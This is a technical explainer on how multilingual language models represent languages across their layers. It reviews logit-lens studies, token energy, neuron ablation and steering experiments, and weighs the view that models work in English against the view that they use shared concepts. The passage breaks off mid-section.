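# How the dominant language changes across the layers of multilingual language models, and whether different layers handle language and task content

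## How a language can be read off a model's layers

A multilingual language model is a neural network that reads and writes text in several human languages with a single set of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of the widely used ones learned mainly from English text, yet they also answer questions in French, Chinese or Russian. It has long been unclear how they get from a question in one of these languages to an answer in the same language. In *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) converted the internal states of two models into words, layer by layer, and found that the words shifted from non-English to English and back again. They took this as a sign that the models solve the task in English. Other researchers have seen similar shifts and explain them differently. Judging between the explanations requires knowing roughly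 how such a model computes and how researchers can assign a language to its internal states, which are lists of numbers.

### The parts of the model

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023 and that many of the early experiments used, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. It splits words into several tokens more often in some languages than in others. In the word lists that Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) compiled for their Llama-2 experiments in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, only 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian were single tokens. Developers of multilingual models therefore use larger vocabularies. BLOOM, an openly available multilingual model, has about 250,000 tokens in its vocabulary. *Multilingual Large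 Language Models*, a survey by Zhu, Supryadi and colleagues (2024), describes vocabulary size as the main architectural difference between multilingual and monolingual models.

Inside the network each token becomes a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 and 8,192 in the largest. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest model and 80 in the largest. The vector that represents one token at one layer is its hidden state. A layer computes a change and adds it to the hidden state that it receives:

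h_i^(j) = h_i^(j−1) + f_j( h_1^(j−1), …, h_i^(j−1) )

Here i is the token's position in the text, j is the layer, and f_j is the function that layer computes. Each layer adds to a running total, so researchers also call the sequence of hidden states the residual stream. The update at position i depends only on that token and the ones before it. Models of this type, called decoders, generate text by predicting the next token, appending it and running again.

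f_j consists of attention and a feed-forward network. Attention carries information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value vector from each hidden state and combines them as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the number of dimensions in the query and key vectors. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the second token's value vector is added to the first token's result. In "the capital of France is", attention can bring information about "France" to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. The feed-forward network processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by two weight matrices, W_gate and W_up, combines the results into a longer vector, and uses a third matrix, W_down, to return it to the original size.

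The output step comes after the last layer. A further matrix, the unembedding matrix W_U, has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the final hidden state gives each token t a score z_t, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

French, Chinese and English tokens all pass through the same layers and matrices, none of which is specific to one language.

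### Why a mostly English model handles other languages

English makes up 89.7% of Llama-2's training text, German 0.17% and Chinese 0.13%. Because the whole corpus has two trillion tokens, even these small shares amount to 3.4 billion tokens of German and 2.6 billion of Chinese, as Wendler and colleagues point out. Non-English text is still a small share of the training data of Llama-3.1 (2024), at about 5% across more than 30 languages, according to *Language Arithmetics* (2025).

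The amount of German text is probably only part of the answer. A few billion tokens is a small corpus for such models, and a model that learned German from German text alone would have little to learn from. If the languages share internal representations, the model can also apply what it learns from English text to German.

The earlier evidence for sharing came from encoders. An encoder reads a whole text at once and returns a vector for each token, and researchers then train it further on a specific task such as labelling parts of speech. In *First Align, then Predict*, Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021) studied multilingual BERT, a 12-layer encoder trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. They reset a pair of layers to random values, trained the model on a task in one language, and tested it in that language and in others. When the task was English parsing (working out the grammatical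 relations in a sentence), resetting layers 1 and 2 lowered the English score by 0.96 points and the average score on the other languages by 15.77 points. Resetting layers 11 and 12 lowered the English score by 0.09 points and raised the average on the other languages by a point.

What the lower layers had learned therefore mattered little for parsing itself but a great deal for transferring a skill from one language to another. To check whether any unfamiliar text would show the same weakness, Muller and colleagues changed the kind of text while keeping the language. In a similar test, resetting the bottom layers lowered the score by 0.91 points on English literature, compared with 5.82 on French translations of the original English test set. They also compared hidden states for parallel sentences in Russian and English, and found that the similarity rose to about 78% at layer 5 and fell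 after that. They concluded that the lower part of the model aligns languages and the upper part does the task regardless of language, though they noted that Singh and colleagues (2019), working on a different task, had found no such alignment.

It was not obvious that this would carry over to decoders. An encoder that assigns labels such as "noun" never has to return to Russian, because the labels are the same for Russian and English words. But a decoder generating Russian text has to output Russian words, whatever happens in its middle layers.

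### The logit lens

Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so the output step, although designed for the last one, will run on any of them. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 in 2020 and, in the post *interpreting GPT*, called the method the logit lens. For a hidden state h from any layer it gives

p = softmax(W_U h)

which is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. (In practice h first goes through the same rescaling that the model applies before its own output step.) Researchers often look only at the most probable token and speak of it as the word that the layer "decodes" to.

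The lens is not guaranteed to produce sensible output. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing any information, and the lens would produce gibberish. It often works, probably because each layer adds to what is already in the residual stream, which tends to keep early and late hidden states in the same coordinate system. In GPT-2, the earliest layers often decoded to nonsense, later layers to reasonable guesses, and the last layers to the final prediction. For example, when given text that broke off at "We train GPT-3, an aut", the model's intermediate guesses included "oreceptor" before it reached the correct continuation, "oregressive".

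The lens recovers a provisional guess at the *next* token. In GPT-2, it almost never recovered the token the model had just read. And nostalgebraist warned that the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it", since a hidden state can hold information unrelated to the next word.

Wendler and colleagues applied the lens to translation. They gave Llama-2 a list of four French words, each followed by its Chinese equivalent, and then the French word "fleur" with the Chinese left blank. The last layer correctly ranks 花 first, but the middle layers decode to "flower", an English word that appears nowhere in the prompt. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "flower", 花 and "stone", and the lens gave them scores of 3, 1 and 0 at a middle layer. Softmax would turn these into probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. 花 would already be a candidate at that layer, and the remaining layers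 would have to raise its score above that of "flower".

A later refinement, the tuned lens, adds a correction for each layer before the output step, trained so that the result matches the model's final prediction. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) introduced it because the plain logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM. But if a middle layer gives "flower" the higher probability and the final answer is 花, the correction will tend to erase the evidence of English. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens for this reason.

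### From decoded words to a language ratio

A decoded token has no language label, and many tokens belong to several languages. "An" is a word in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing 139 Chinese words in advance, each a single token in Llama-2's vocabulary with a single-token English translation. At each layer they could then compare the probability of the Chinese word with that of its English translation. The comparison is clear, but it works only when the experimenter knows the right answer beforehand and the answer is one word.

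Zhao and colleagues wanted a measure for ordinary queries, so they labelled everything that came out:

1. Give the model a query in a language other than English and record the hidden states at every layer.
2. Decode those hidden states into tokens from the model's own vocabulary.
3. Run each token through cld3, a language detector from Google, which returns a language and a flag for whether the guess is reliable. If it is unreliable, file the token as a non-word.
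4. For each layer, work out what share of the tokens is English and what share is not.

The result is the language ratio of that layer. It is unclear from the description of the labelling whether non-words stay in the total, and this affects the figures. In an invented example, a layer yields 200 tokens, of which cld3 labels 120 as English and 50 as Chinese and marks 30 as unreliable. English has 60% of all 200 tokens, or 71% of the 170 with a usable label, while Chinese has 25% or 29%. The gap between the two methods is larger for a layer that decodes mostly to fragments. With 20 English tokens, 30 Chinese and 150 unreliable ones, the English share is 10% by the first method and 40% by the second. The choice of method does not affect which language is ahead at a given layer, but it can change the shape of a curve drawn across layers if some of them produce many more fragments than others.

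Zhao and colleagues' curve has three stretches. Early layers decode to non-English tokens, middle layers mostly to English ones, and the last layers mostly to non-English ones again, matching the query. Some non-English tokens remain throughout the English stretch. Their experiments based on this observation used Vicuna 7B, a chat model derived from Llama-2, and Mistral 7B, both 32-layer models from 2023. They also examined a version of Llama with heavy further training on Chinese, and its middle layers decoded to Chinese. The middle layers therefore seem to decode mostly to the dominant language, the one most common in a model's training data, which is English in most models.

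Researchers have since refined the labelling. Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LinguaMap*, join the decoded tokens into whole words before they ask for a language, because a fragment is so often ambiguous. Their language identifier returns a probability for each language instead of a single label, and they average these over the M words decoded at layer l:

P^(l)(language) = (1/M) Σ_j p_j^(l)(language)

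Methods that work token by token cannot tell some languages apart. Japanese and Chinese share so many characters that *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a study of Japanese, only distinguishes English from non-English in its results.

Qwen-3-32B, a 64-layer model from 2025, reproduces the curve's late turn away from English but not its non-English opening. Tamo and colleagues found that English dominated from the early layers on, whatever the language of the prompt, and that the prompt's own language became more prominent only after layer 55. In BLOOM, they found that English stayed below 10% at every layer. That result needs some caution because Belrose and colleagues found the logit lens unreliable on some models, including BLOOM.

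*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) traces the rise and fall of English in more detail, using prompts that lead from English to Nynorsk, one of the two written standards of Norwegian. The total probability of English function words (grammatical words with little content of their own) climbs from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then drops to 0.03 by layer 33. Because the prompts start in English, they are evidence only about the second half of the curve, the shift from English to the output language. They do show that English can become prominent in the middle of a model and mostly disappear before the answer.

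### Changing the model to test a reading

The logit lens is an observational method, so it cannot determine whether a model uses the English decoded from its middle layers or whether that English is a by-product of something else. To test this, researchers alter the computation and see how the output changes, and two kinds of alteration recur in the literature.

One method is to switch off neurons. Zhao and colleagues define a neuron as a single row or column of a weight matrix and deactivate it by setting its weights to zero; other researchers set a neuron's output to zero instead. In the feed-forward network the two have much the same effect, because column k of W_up is used to compute the kth number of the intermediate vector, and setting that column to zero makes the number zero too. If deactivating a set of neurons ruins a model's French but not its English, and deactivating the same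 number of random neurons does no harm, then the set contributes specifically to French.

The other method is activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) writes this as h_i^(j)(T) = h_i′^(j)(S), meaning that the state at position i′ and layer j of the source run S replaces the state at position i and the same layer of the target run T. Suppose the source prompt asks for "book" in Italian and the target prompt asks for "lemon" in Chinese. If the patched run produces "limone", Italian for "lemon", the copied state carried the output language but not the concept. If it produces "libro", Italian for "book", the copied state carried both.

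### Three views of the curve

The shift from non-English to English and back is compatible with at least three accounts of what the layers do.

On the English-workflow view, held by Zhao and colleagues, the model translates the query into English, solves the task in English, and translates the answer back. On the shared-concept view, proposed by Wendler and colleagues, the middle layers represent concepts common to all languages, in a space that lies closest to the dominant language. On this view, "flower" decodes from the middle of Llama-2 because the English word is the nearest label for the concept, and the model need not have translated anything into English. On the persistent-language view, every layer keeps strong information about the input language, even a layer that decodes to English. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, distinguish three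 similar possibilities: a space centred on English, a space that belongs to no language, and a space that depends on the input language. They favour the first. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, are more doubtful that the lens can settle the question, because they find considerably less English with a probe that compares the positions of the same hidden states without decoding them into words.

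## The view that models solve tasks in English and translate back

According to the English-workflow view, the middle layers decode to English because the model is working in English there. Zhao and colleagues call their version MWork, short for multilingual workflow. In MWork, the early (understanding) layers interpret the query in English, the middle (task-solving) layers find the answer in English, and the final (generation) layers express it in the language of the query. Given a French question about the main religion of Thailand, the model would turn the question into English, arrive at "Buddhism", and then produce "bouddhisme".

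### From the curve to a workflow

The three stages follow the three stretches of the language-ratio curve. To explain why some non-English tokens persist in the middle stage, Zhao and colleagues examined language-specific neurons, which they defined as neurons whose removal noticeably changes a layer's output for every text they tried in a given language. In Mistral's task-solving layers, the number of these neurons fell in attention but stayed about level in the feed-forward networks. The researchers inferred that attention reasons in English while the feed-forward networks supply knowledge from several languages. This fits earlier work on English, in which Geva and colleagues (2021) described feed-forward networks as a kind of memory for facts and Hou and colleagues (2023) connected attention with multi-step reasoning.

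The neuron count shows that fewer attention neurons matter to French or Chinese in particular. That would happen if attention operated in English, but also if it operated in a form common to all languages, so the count is weaker evidence for English than it looks. Zhao and colleagues themselves describe the neurons behind basic understanding and reasoning as language-agnostic, and in one place they describe the first stage as a conversion into "a unified representation". Under that description, MWork is hard to tell apart from the shared-concept view. The English-workflow view differs in making the stronger claim that the unified representation is English.

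### Why a model might translate internally

A model trained mostly on English would have less to learn if it translated internally. Suppose it has to handle 10 languages and 100 skills. Learning every skill separately in every language would require 1,000 mechanisms. Learning each skill once, in English, would require 100, plus two for each of the other nine languages to translate into and out of English, for a total of 118. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar choice between having a separate region of the hidden states for each language and having a shared space that early layers map into and final layers map out of.

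Almost all of this saving would remain, though, if the shared space belonged to no language. Each of the ten languages would need a conversion into it and another out of it, bringing the total to 120 pieces instead of 118. A model probably develops its English skills well before it has seen enough Chinese to do much with it, which makes English a plausible pivot language, but the argument from economy fits the shared-concept view about as well.

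### Which words appear first in English

The most detailed evidence from ordinary sentences comes from Schut and colleagues. They tested four open models, trained on very different numbers of languages, in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. In each language, they used ten prompts for each of 72 words, such as "animal" and "money". Each prompt was an unfinished sentence that could continue in several ways. OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted the material, and native speakers corrected it.

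Each model generated 720 sentences. For every word in them, Schut and colleagues used the logit lens to check whether an English equivalent appeared in the layers. GPT-4o picked the closest match from a list of decoded English words and graded it from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (exact translation). The researchers counted a word as passing through English if its match received a 4 or 5.

Across the four models, nouns and verbs often passed through English, but prepositions, determiners and conjunctions seldom did so in Llama and Aya. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat with the words "eau", "lac" and "soleil", its layers first decoded to "water", "lake" and "sun". The grammatical words "du" and "le" had no English stage. In a Dutch sentence, "growing" appeared in the layers several tokens before the model wrote "kweken", the Dutch verb for it, which suggests that the model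 may plan some words ahead in English.

The share of generated words that passed through English varied a good deal between models:

| Model | Training languages | Dutch | French | German | Mandarin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 72% | 67% | 72% | 71% | 70% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% | 63% | 71% | 69% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 51% | 57% | 58% | 55% | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 58% | 49% | 50% | 41% | 50% |

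Some matches in the European languages are ambiguous because the word is spelled the same in English, like "water" in Dutch. Mandarin has no such overlap, so shared spelling cannot explain its figures of 41% to 71%. The averages fall as the number of training languages rises, but that number doesn't fully explain the differences between models. Mixtral and Llama were both trained on French and German, and they still differ by 6 points in French and 13 in German. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models may have less room for separate representations, but Aya has half as many parameters as Llama and passes the fewest words through English.

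The grading is also fairly generous. In one worked example that Schut and colleagues gave GPT-4o, the Dutch "waarop" ("on which") counts as passing through English because "how" is among the decoded words. Even so, half of Aya's words had no English stage. A model that composed a sentence in English and then translated it would presumably need the English grammatical words as well as the nouns. The results better fit the narrower claim that Schut and colleagues settle on, which is that models choose content words in a space close to English and handle grammatical words in the language of the prompt.

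### What the view predicts

If the layers do divide the work as MWork describes, changing particular layers should have particular effects:

1. Damaging one language's neurons in the understanding layers should lower comprehension in that language and leave English almost untouched.
2. Damaging them in the generation layers should impair writing in that language, but not understanding it or writing English.
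3. Damaging the task-solving layers should hurt all languages together, because all of them depend on the same English reasoning.
4. The language that decodes from the middle layers should follow the training data, so that a model trained mainly on Chinese works in Chinese.
5. An intervention should help at the layers where the workflow places the step that has gone wrong.

Zhao and colleagues tested the stages by deactivating neurons. They considered a stage confirmed if this clearly lowered scores on the matching task in other languages but barely lowered them in English.

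Wu and colleagues found that the middle layers of Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, were closer to Chinese than to English even when the model read English text, as the view predicts. But in BLOOM, whose training data are more balanced, no language clearly dominated the middle layers, and the tokens nearest to their representations were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, report that the 8-billion-parameter Aya-23 draws on related languages when it translates, rather than a single pivot. The "English" in the view's name therefore stands for the dominant language, and a model without one may have no working language.

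The best evidence on interventions comes from factual recall. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.2-3B on 2,862 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish in *Paths Not Taken*. When the model answered Japanese prompts correctly, the English answer began to rise around layer 10 and ranked first on average at layer 21. The Japanese answer overtook it only in the last layers. But the model was right only 21.3% of the time. In 21.7% of the failures, it had the right answer in English but did not translate it into the target language. In the other failures, the English answer never ranked first.

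The model translated 56.1% of the same answers correctly when a prompt asked it to, so poor translation skill does not fully explain the failed conversions. Lu and colleagues therefore took the average hidden state during translation prompts, subtracted the average during factual questions, and added the difference to the hidden state at layer 21 while the model was answering a question. When the English answer was right, the final answer was also correct 67.74% of the time, up from 39.56%. They made a second vector from prompts with worked examples to strengthen the recall stage. With both vectors, accuracy rose by 19.04 points on average and by 37.6 points in the weakest language.

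Lu and colleagues' results suggest that models do work through English internally, but that this process often fails. That would explain why Etxaniz and colleagues (2023) found that models do better when told to translate a question into English before answering it. Their finding would otherwise count against the view, since the instruction should make little difference if models already did this well internally.

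Much of this would also be true of a model with a shared concept space. Such a model needs early layers to convert French into concepts and late layers to convert concepts back into French, so damage at either end should affect only French, while damage in the middle should affect every language. Its concept space could also lie closest to the language most common in its training data. The predictions are therefore a better test of whether the work is divided by layer than of whether the middle layers work in English.

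### Whether English words show translation

The case that models solve tasks in English therefore rests mostly on the logit lens. Lu and colleagues reason that if a model worked in an interlingua, a code belonging to no human language, the lens should show no consistent language in the middle layers. This inference holds only if the interlingua is equally far from all languages.

The lens always returns a word, even if the hidden state doesn't contain one. Suppose a hidden state had only two dimensions, one for the concept and one for the language, with English at the positive end. Suppose also that the vocabulary had only two words, "flower" with output row (1, 1) and 花 with output row (1, −1). A hidden state of (3, 0.5) is nearly all concept and leans only slightly towards English. It scores 3.5 for "flower" and 2.5 for 花, so softmax gives "flower" 73% and 花 27%. A state of (3, 3) leans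 much further towards English and also decodes to "flower". The top word is the same for both states, although only the second looks much like a translation.

Wendler and colleagues make essentially this objection, attributing the English words to a bias toward English in the concept space. Translation would be expected to produce closeness to English words, but that closeness does not establish that translation took place.

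A model can also solve a problem first and translate afterwards without using English. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B translate words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages. Of the correct final answers, 91.6% in Llama and 92.6% in Aya had already appeared at an earlier layer in another language. This strongly supports a late translation step, at least in a task that involves little beyond working out what a word means. However, English made up only 48.5% of the correct intermediate answers in Llama and 30.7% in Aya, even though the instructions were always in English. Most of the rest were in other widely used languages.

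*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also describes three phases. It uses a trained substitute for the feed-forward networks to break their activity into separate features, and traces which features contribute to an answer. In Llama-3.2-1B, the early and late features were specific to a language, while those in between were language-neutral rather than English.

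A single English word also cannot always carry a distinction that other languages make. Chinese has separate words for an older brother (哥哥) and a younger one (弟弟), while English "brother" covers both. A model that translated only through the English word would lose the distinction. If a model keeps it when translating from Chinese into Japanese, which also has two words, its middle layers must hold more than "brother". The English-workflow view can account for this if the hidden state holds an English word along with further details, but that version is closer to the shared-concept view.

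### The reply from steering

The best reply to these doubts is an experiment in which English changes what the model writes. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the hidden state to push the output towards a topic:

h_l ← h_l + γ·v_l, where for example v_l = h_l(love) − h_l(hate)

Here l is the layer and γ sets the steering strength. Schut and colleagues computed topic vectors like this from sentences in each language they studied. They also added a vector for the output language, such as the difference between Dutch and English sentences. They counted steering as successful if the model then wrote a sentence that contained the target word and the text was not stuttering or incoherent.

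English topic vectors generally worked best, even when the prompt and the desired output were in another language. For getting a model to write about animals in Dutch, a vector from English sentences usually worked better than one from Dutch sentences. English vectors were also the least sensitive to the choice of layer. Schut and colleagues argue that if concepts were universal, vectors from every language should work about equally well. They conclude that the models select these words in English.

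The result rules out one sceptical explanation, that the English in the middle layers is a by-product the model never uses. It is less clear that the result rules out a shared concept space. Topic vectors from different languages pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. A model may also process English sentences better and produce cleaner vectors from them, in which case the English vector would be the best estimate of a concept that belongs to no single language.

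Schut and colleagues also mixed the hidden states for the same fact in two languages, such as the capital of Canada in Dutch and in English. Accuracy with the mixed states was generally between the scores for the two languages, which suggests that the languages share a representation of the fact. The models tended to answer in English. This fits an English-centred space, but Schut and colleagues acknowledge that models trained mainly on English often switch to English anyway.

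The size of the English advantage depends on the experiment. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that Wu and colleagues found English steering only comparable to steering in the target language, or slightly better. In the newest comparison, *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) steered three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters towards positive or negative text in 11 languages. They used vectors from either an English word list or word lists in all 11 languages combined, and counted an attempt as successful if the text had the right sentiment and language.

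In Gemma-3, the combined vector raised the success rate from 54.7% to 60.7% in Basque and from 54.6% to 58.9% in Hausa, but the English vector did better in Japanese, at 80.2% against 76.8%. The English vector also did better in Chinese in Qwen-3, at 53.4% against 48.0%. Neither vector came from the target language alone, so this does not directly repeat the earlier test. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model always uses English directions.

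Laurent and colleagues think vector length explains part of the difference. In their account, English vectors are long, and at high strength they can push a less well-represented language into incoherent text. Length could also distort the comparison in English's favor, because Schut and colleagues settled on a single strength of 5 for topic vectors, and a longer vector pushes harder at the same strength. Showing that English provides a better direction and not just a stronger push would require vectors of equal length.

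## The view that the middle layers hold shared concepts, not English

Wendler and colleagues tested the popular belief that models trained mostly on English process text in English and translate it only at the end. They found plenty of English in the middle layers of Llama-2, but concluded from the geometry of the hidden states that the model was working with concepts shared across languages rather than with English.

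### Tasks with one right answer

They gave the model three tasks, each with a single correct next word. The translation task was the list of word pairs that ends with "fleur". In the repetition task, the prompt listed each word twice, and the model had to copy the last one. In the cloze task, it had to fill a gap in a sentence, such as one about an object used in soccer and basketball ("ball"). GPT-4 wrote the English sentences for this task, and DeepL translated them into the other languages.

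The 139 Chinese words were mostly nouns. Wendler and colleagues also translated them into German, French and Russian, and dropped any word that began with the same token as its English equivalent. They dropped "photographier", for example, because it shares the token "photo" with "photograph". This left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. Many of these words span several tokens, so they added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin each word.

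In the translation and cloze tasks, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply and fell again, while the Chinese word's probability grew slowly and overtook it near the end. When Llama-2 translated from German into Chinese, the German word had a probability of about zero at every layer.

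The repetition task is the most puzzling for the English-workflow view, because English came up first in German, French and Russian even though copying a word does not require translating it. In Chinese, the probability of the correct word rose alongside that of the English word or ahead of it, perhaps because all the Chinese words were single tokens. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model must understand the prompt to recognise that it should copy, and that this understanding happens in a space close to English. Mistral 7B behaved like Llama-2 on all three tasks. The smallest Llama-2 also went through English when translating in Estonian, a language with very little training data.

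### Entropy and token energy

The probabilities of two words give little information about the rest of the hidden state, so Wendler and colleagues added two measurements. The first is the entropy of the lens's prediction, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. It would be about 15 bits if the probability were spread evenly over Llama-2's 32,000 tokens, and one bit if it were split evenly between two.

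The second measurement, token energy, captures how much of the hidden state bears on the next word at all. Any part of the hidden state at right angles to every row of the unembedding matrix leaves the tokens' scores unchanged. In Llama-2 the rows do reach into every dimension, but unevenly, with a quarter of the principal directions accounting for half of their variance. This leaves room for information that later layers can use but that the logit lens barely registers. Token energy is

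E(h)² = [ (1/v) · ‖Ûh‖² / ‖h‖² ] / [ (1/v²) · ‖ÛÛᵀ‖_F² ]

where v is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and Û is the unembedding matrix with each row scaled to length one. The top line is the average squared cosine between the hidden state and the tokens. The bottom line is the same average between the tokens themselves (‖·‖_F² is the sum of the squares of all the entries in a matrix). A hidden state with an energy of 100% is as close to the tokens as a typical token is.

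Suppose there are three dimensions and two tokens, "flower" at (1, 0, 0) and 花 at (0, 1, 0). For a hidden state of (3, 0, 0), the lens gives "flower" a score of 3 and 花 a score of 0, which softmax turns into 95% for "flower". The lens gives the same scores and the same probability for a hidden state of (3, 0, 9). But the first state has a token energy of 100% and the second only 32%, because most of the second's length lies in the third dimension, where both tokens are zero.

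In the largest Llama-2, translating into Chinese, the measurements divide the 80 layers into three phases:

| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to about 30% | Chinese |

### From low energy to a concept space

In the middle phase, the lens assigned high probability to an English word, but the hidden state moved no closer to the tokens overall. Token energy stayed almost flat until about layer 70 and rose as Chinese took over. If the middle layers had represented "flower" in the way that later layers represent 花, token energy should have risen along with the probability of the English word.

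Wendler and colleagues therefore describe three phases. In the first, the model builds a representation of the input, for example by joining the fragments of a word. In the second, the hidden state represents a concept, together with the context and the language the answer should be in. It lies near all the words that could express the concept, and nearest to the English ones because the training data contained so much English. In the third, the model turns the concept into a word of the target language and discards information that is no longer useful. They conclude that the internal common language consists of "concepts that are biased toward English".

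They illustrate this with a path on a sphere. Llama-2 rescales its hidden states to a fixed length, so they lie on a sphere in 8,192 dimensions. In the simplified three-dimensional picture, all the tokens sit on the equator, with English on the left and Chinese on the right. The front-to-back direction stands for meaning, here how sweet something is, and the vertical direction holds everything else. The hidden state starts at the north pole, far from every token. It moves down towards the concept of sweetness, where the English word is closer than the Chinese one. It then moves along the equator to the Chinese word for "sweet".

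Token energy is weaker evidence against English than this picture suggests. It reaches only about 30% even in the last layers, when the model is about to output a Chinese word, so low energy does not show that a hidden state belongs to no language. A model that read, reasoned and wrote entirely in English would also need to carry context through its middle layers, so its energy there would probably be low too. The measurement is evidence against a crude form of the English-workflow view, in which the model completes an answer in English before starting to translate it. It does not rule out a model that reasons with context-rich English representations.

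### A hub for languages, code and images

If the middle layers represent concepts, they should do so for more than single words, and perhaps for inputs that are not in a human language. Wu and colleagues tested this under the name of the semantic hub hypothesis, after a theory in neuroscience that one region of the brain connects knowledge from sight, hearing and language. They compared hidden states by cosine similarity. Because almost any two hidden states in the same layer may look similar, they asked whether a text was closer to its translation than to an unrelated text:

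sim(h(x), h(translation of x)) > sim(h(x), h(unrelated text))

One study ran 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences through four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The similarity between translations peaked above 80%, and it exceeded that of unrelated pairs by the most in the middle layers. BLOOM showed the same pattern, although it has no dominant language and its middle layers decode mostly to meaningless symbols. A shared space can therefore exist without English or any other language being readable in it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the languages share a space only because the model translates them all into one of them.

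In arithmetic, "5+3" was also closer to "two plus six" than to expressions with a different value, even though the two share no symbols or numbers. Wu and colleagues also compared sentences with their formal logical structures. They swapped the names of two people in the structure, which changed its meaning but not its words. In the Llama models, the sentence was still closer to the correct structure. In two models that accept images, pictures were closer to their own captions than to mismatched ones, but the difference was smaller than for translations.

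The logit lens showed English in all these settings. At the commas inside Python lists, Llama-2's middle layers gave "and" a higher probability than the code that came next. Before an argument of a Python function, their representations were often closer to the argument's name, such as "end", than to the value the programmer had written. When the image model LLaVA processed a patch of plain colour, the nearest token in some middle layers was the English name of that colour more than 20% of the time.

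These results suggest that different inputs reach a common representation for which English words are the closest labels. This seems a more natural explanation than translation into English, since it is a stretch to say that a patch of red is translated. But a model that represented its inputs in English would also produce "red" and "and", so the wider range of inputs doesn't by itself rule out English.

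### Changing the hub through English

To find out whether models use this space, Wu and colleagues altered hidden states with vectors from English and looked for effects in other kinds of input. For Spanish and Chinese text, they took the difference between the hidden states for "good" and "bad" and added it at layer 17. They compared this with vectors from the Spanish or Chinese words for "good" and "bad". An automatic classifier scored the sentiment of what the model wrote, with higher scores for more positive text:

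| Model and text | No steering | Positive, own language | Positive, English | Negative, own language | Negative, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, Spanish | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.125 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3, Chinese | 0.178 | 0.153 | 0.179 | 0.152 | 0.161 |
| Llama-2, Spanish | 0.144 | 0.164 | 0.149 | 0.143 | 0.097 |
| Llama-2, Chinese | 0.223 | 0.359 | 0.227 | 0.117 | 0.156 |

Most of these effects of steering in English are small, although Wu and colleagues regard it as consistently successful. The shifts in the Llama-3 scores were about as large as the standard deviation between runs (0.02 to 0.04), and the positive Chinese vector made Chinese text slightly more negative. The largest rise, to 0.359 in Llama-2, came with text so garbled that its average perplexity (a measure of how unlikely the text is) went from 15 to 546. Only the drop from 0.144 to 0.097 is clearly an effect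 of English on another language. Steering in English may have worked about as well as steering in the text's own language partly because neither had much effect.

The interventions outside human language were much more effective. In one, the model had to complete expressions such as "4=1+3". Just before the final number, Wu and colleagues added the difference between the hidden states for "two" and "three", taken from English sentences. They expected the model to write 2 and then add the missing 1, giving "4=1+2+1". It did so in over 90% of cases at the most effective intervention strength. The English vector therefore changed the number the model calculated with, as well as the symbol it wrote.

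In another experiment, they showed the image model Chameleon a picture with two colours and replaced the hidden states for one of them with a vector for a third colour, built from English words. They counted a trial as successful only if the model named the new colour and still named the untouched one correctly, which guards against the possibility that the English word simply leaked into the answer. The success rate rose above 80% at some layers. In Python, a vector made from "start" and "end" led Llama-2 to write a range with both a starting point and an end in up to 67% of 159 cases.

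The middle layers' representations therefore affect the output, and English vectors can change them. The shared-concept view predicts this, but so does the English-workflow view, since a model that worked in English should also respond to English vectors.

### Opposites in three languages

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines the mechanism more closely in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. As in the transcoder study of Llama-3.2-1B, they used a trained substitute for the feed-forward networks. They traced how the substitute's features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing, influence one another and the answer.

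In all three languages, the same features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness. Other features detected the prompt's language, for instance from an opening quotation mark in French text. Near the output, the features for largeness and for French combined to produce "grand". Of the 27 features in the shared part of the circuit, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to remain in the researchers' simplified diagram for every language.

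The researchers then changed one part of the circuit at a time:

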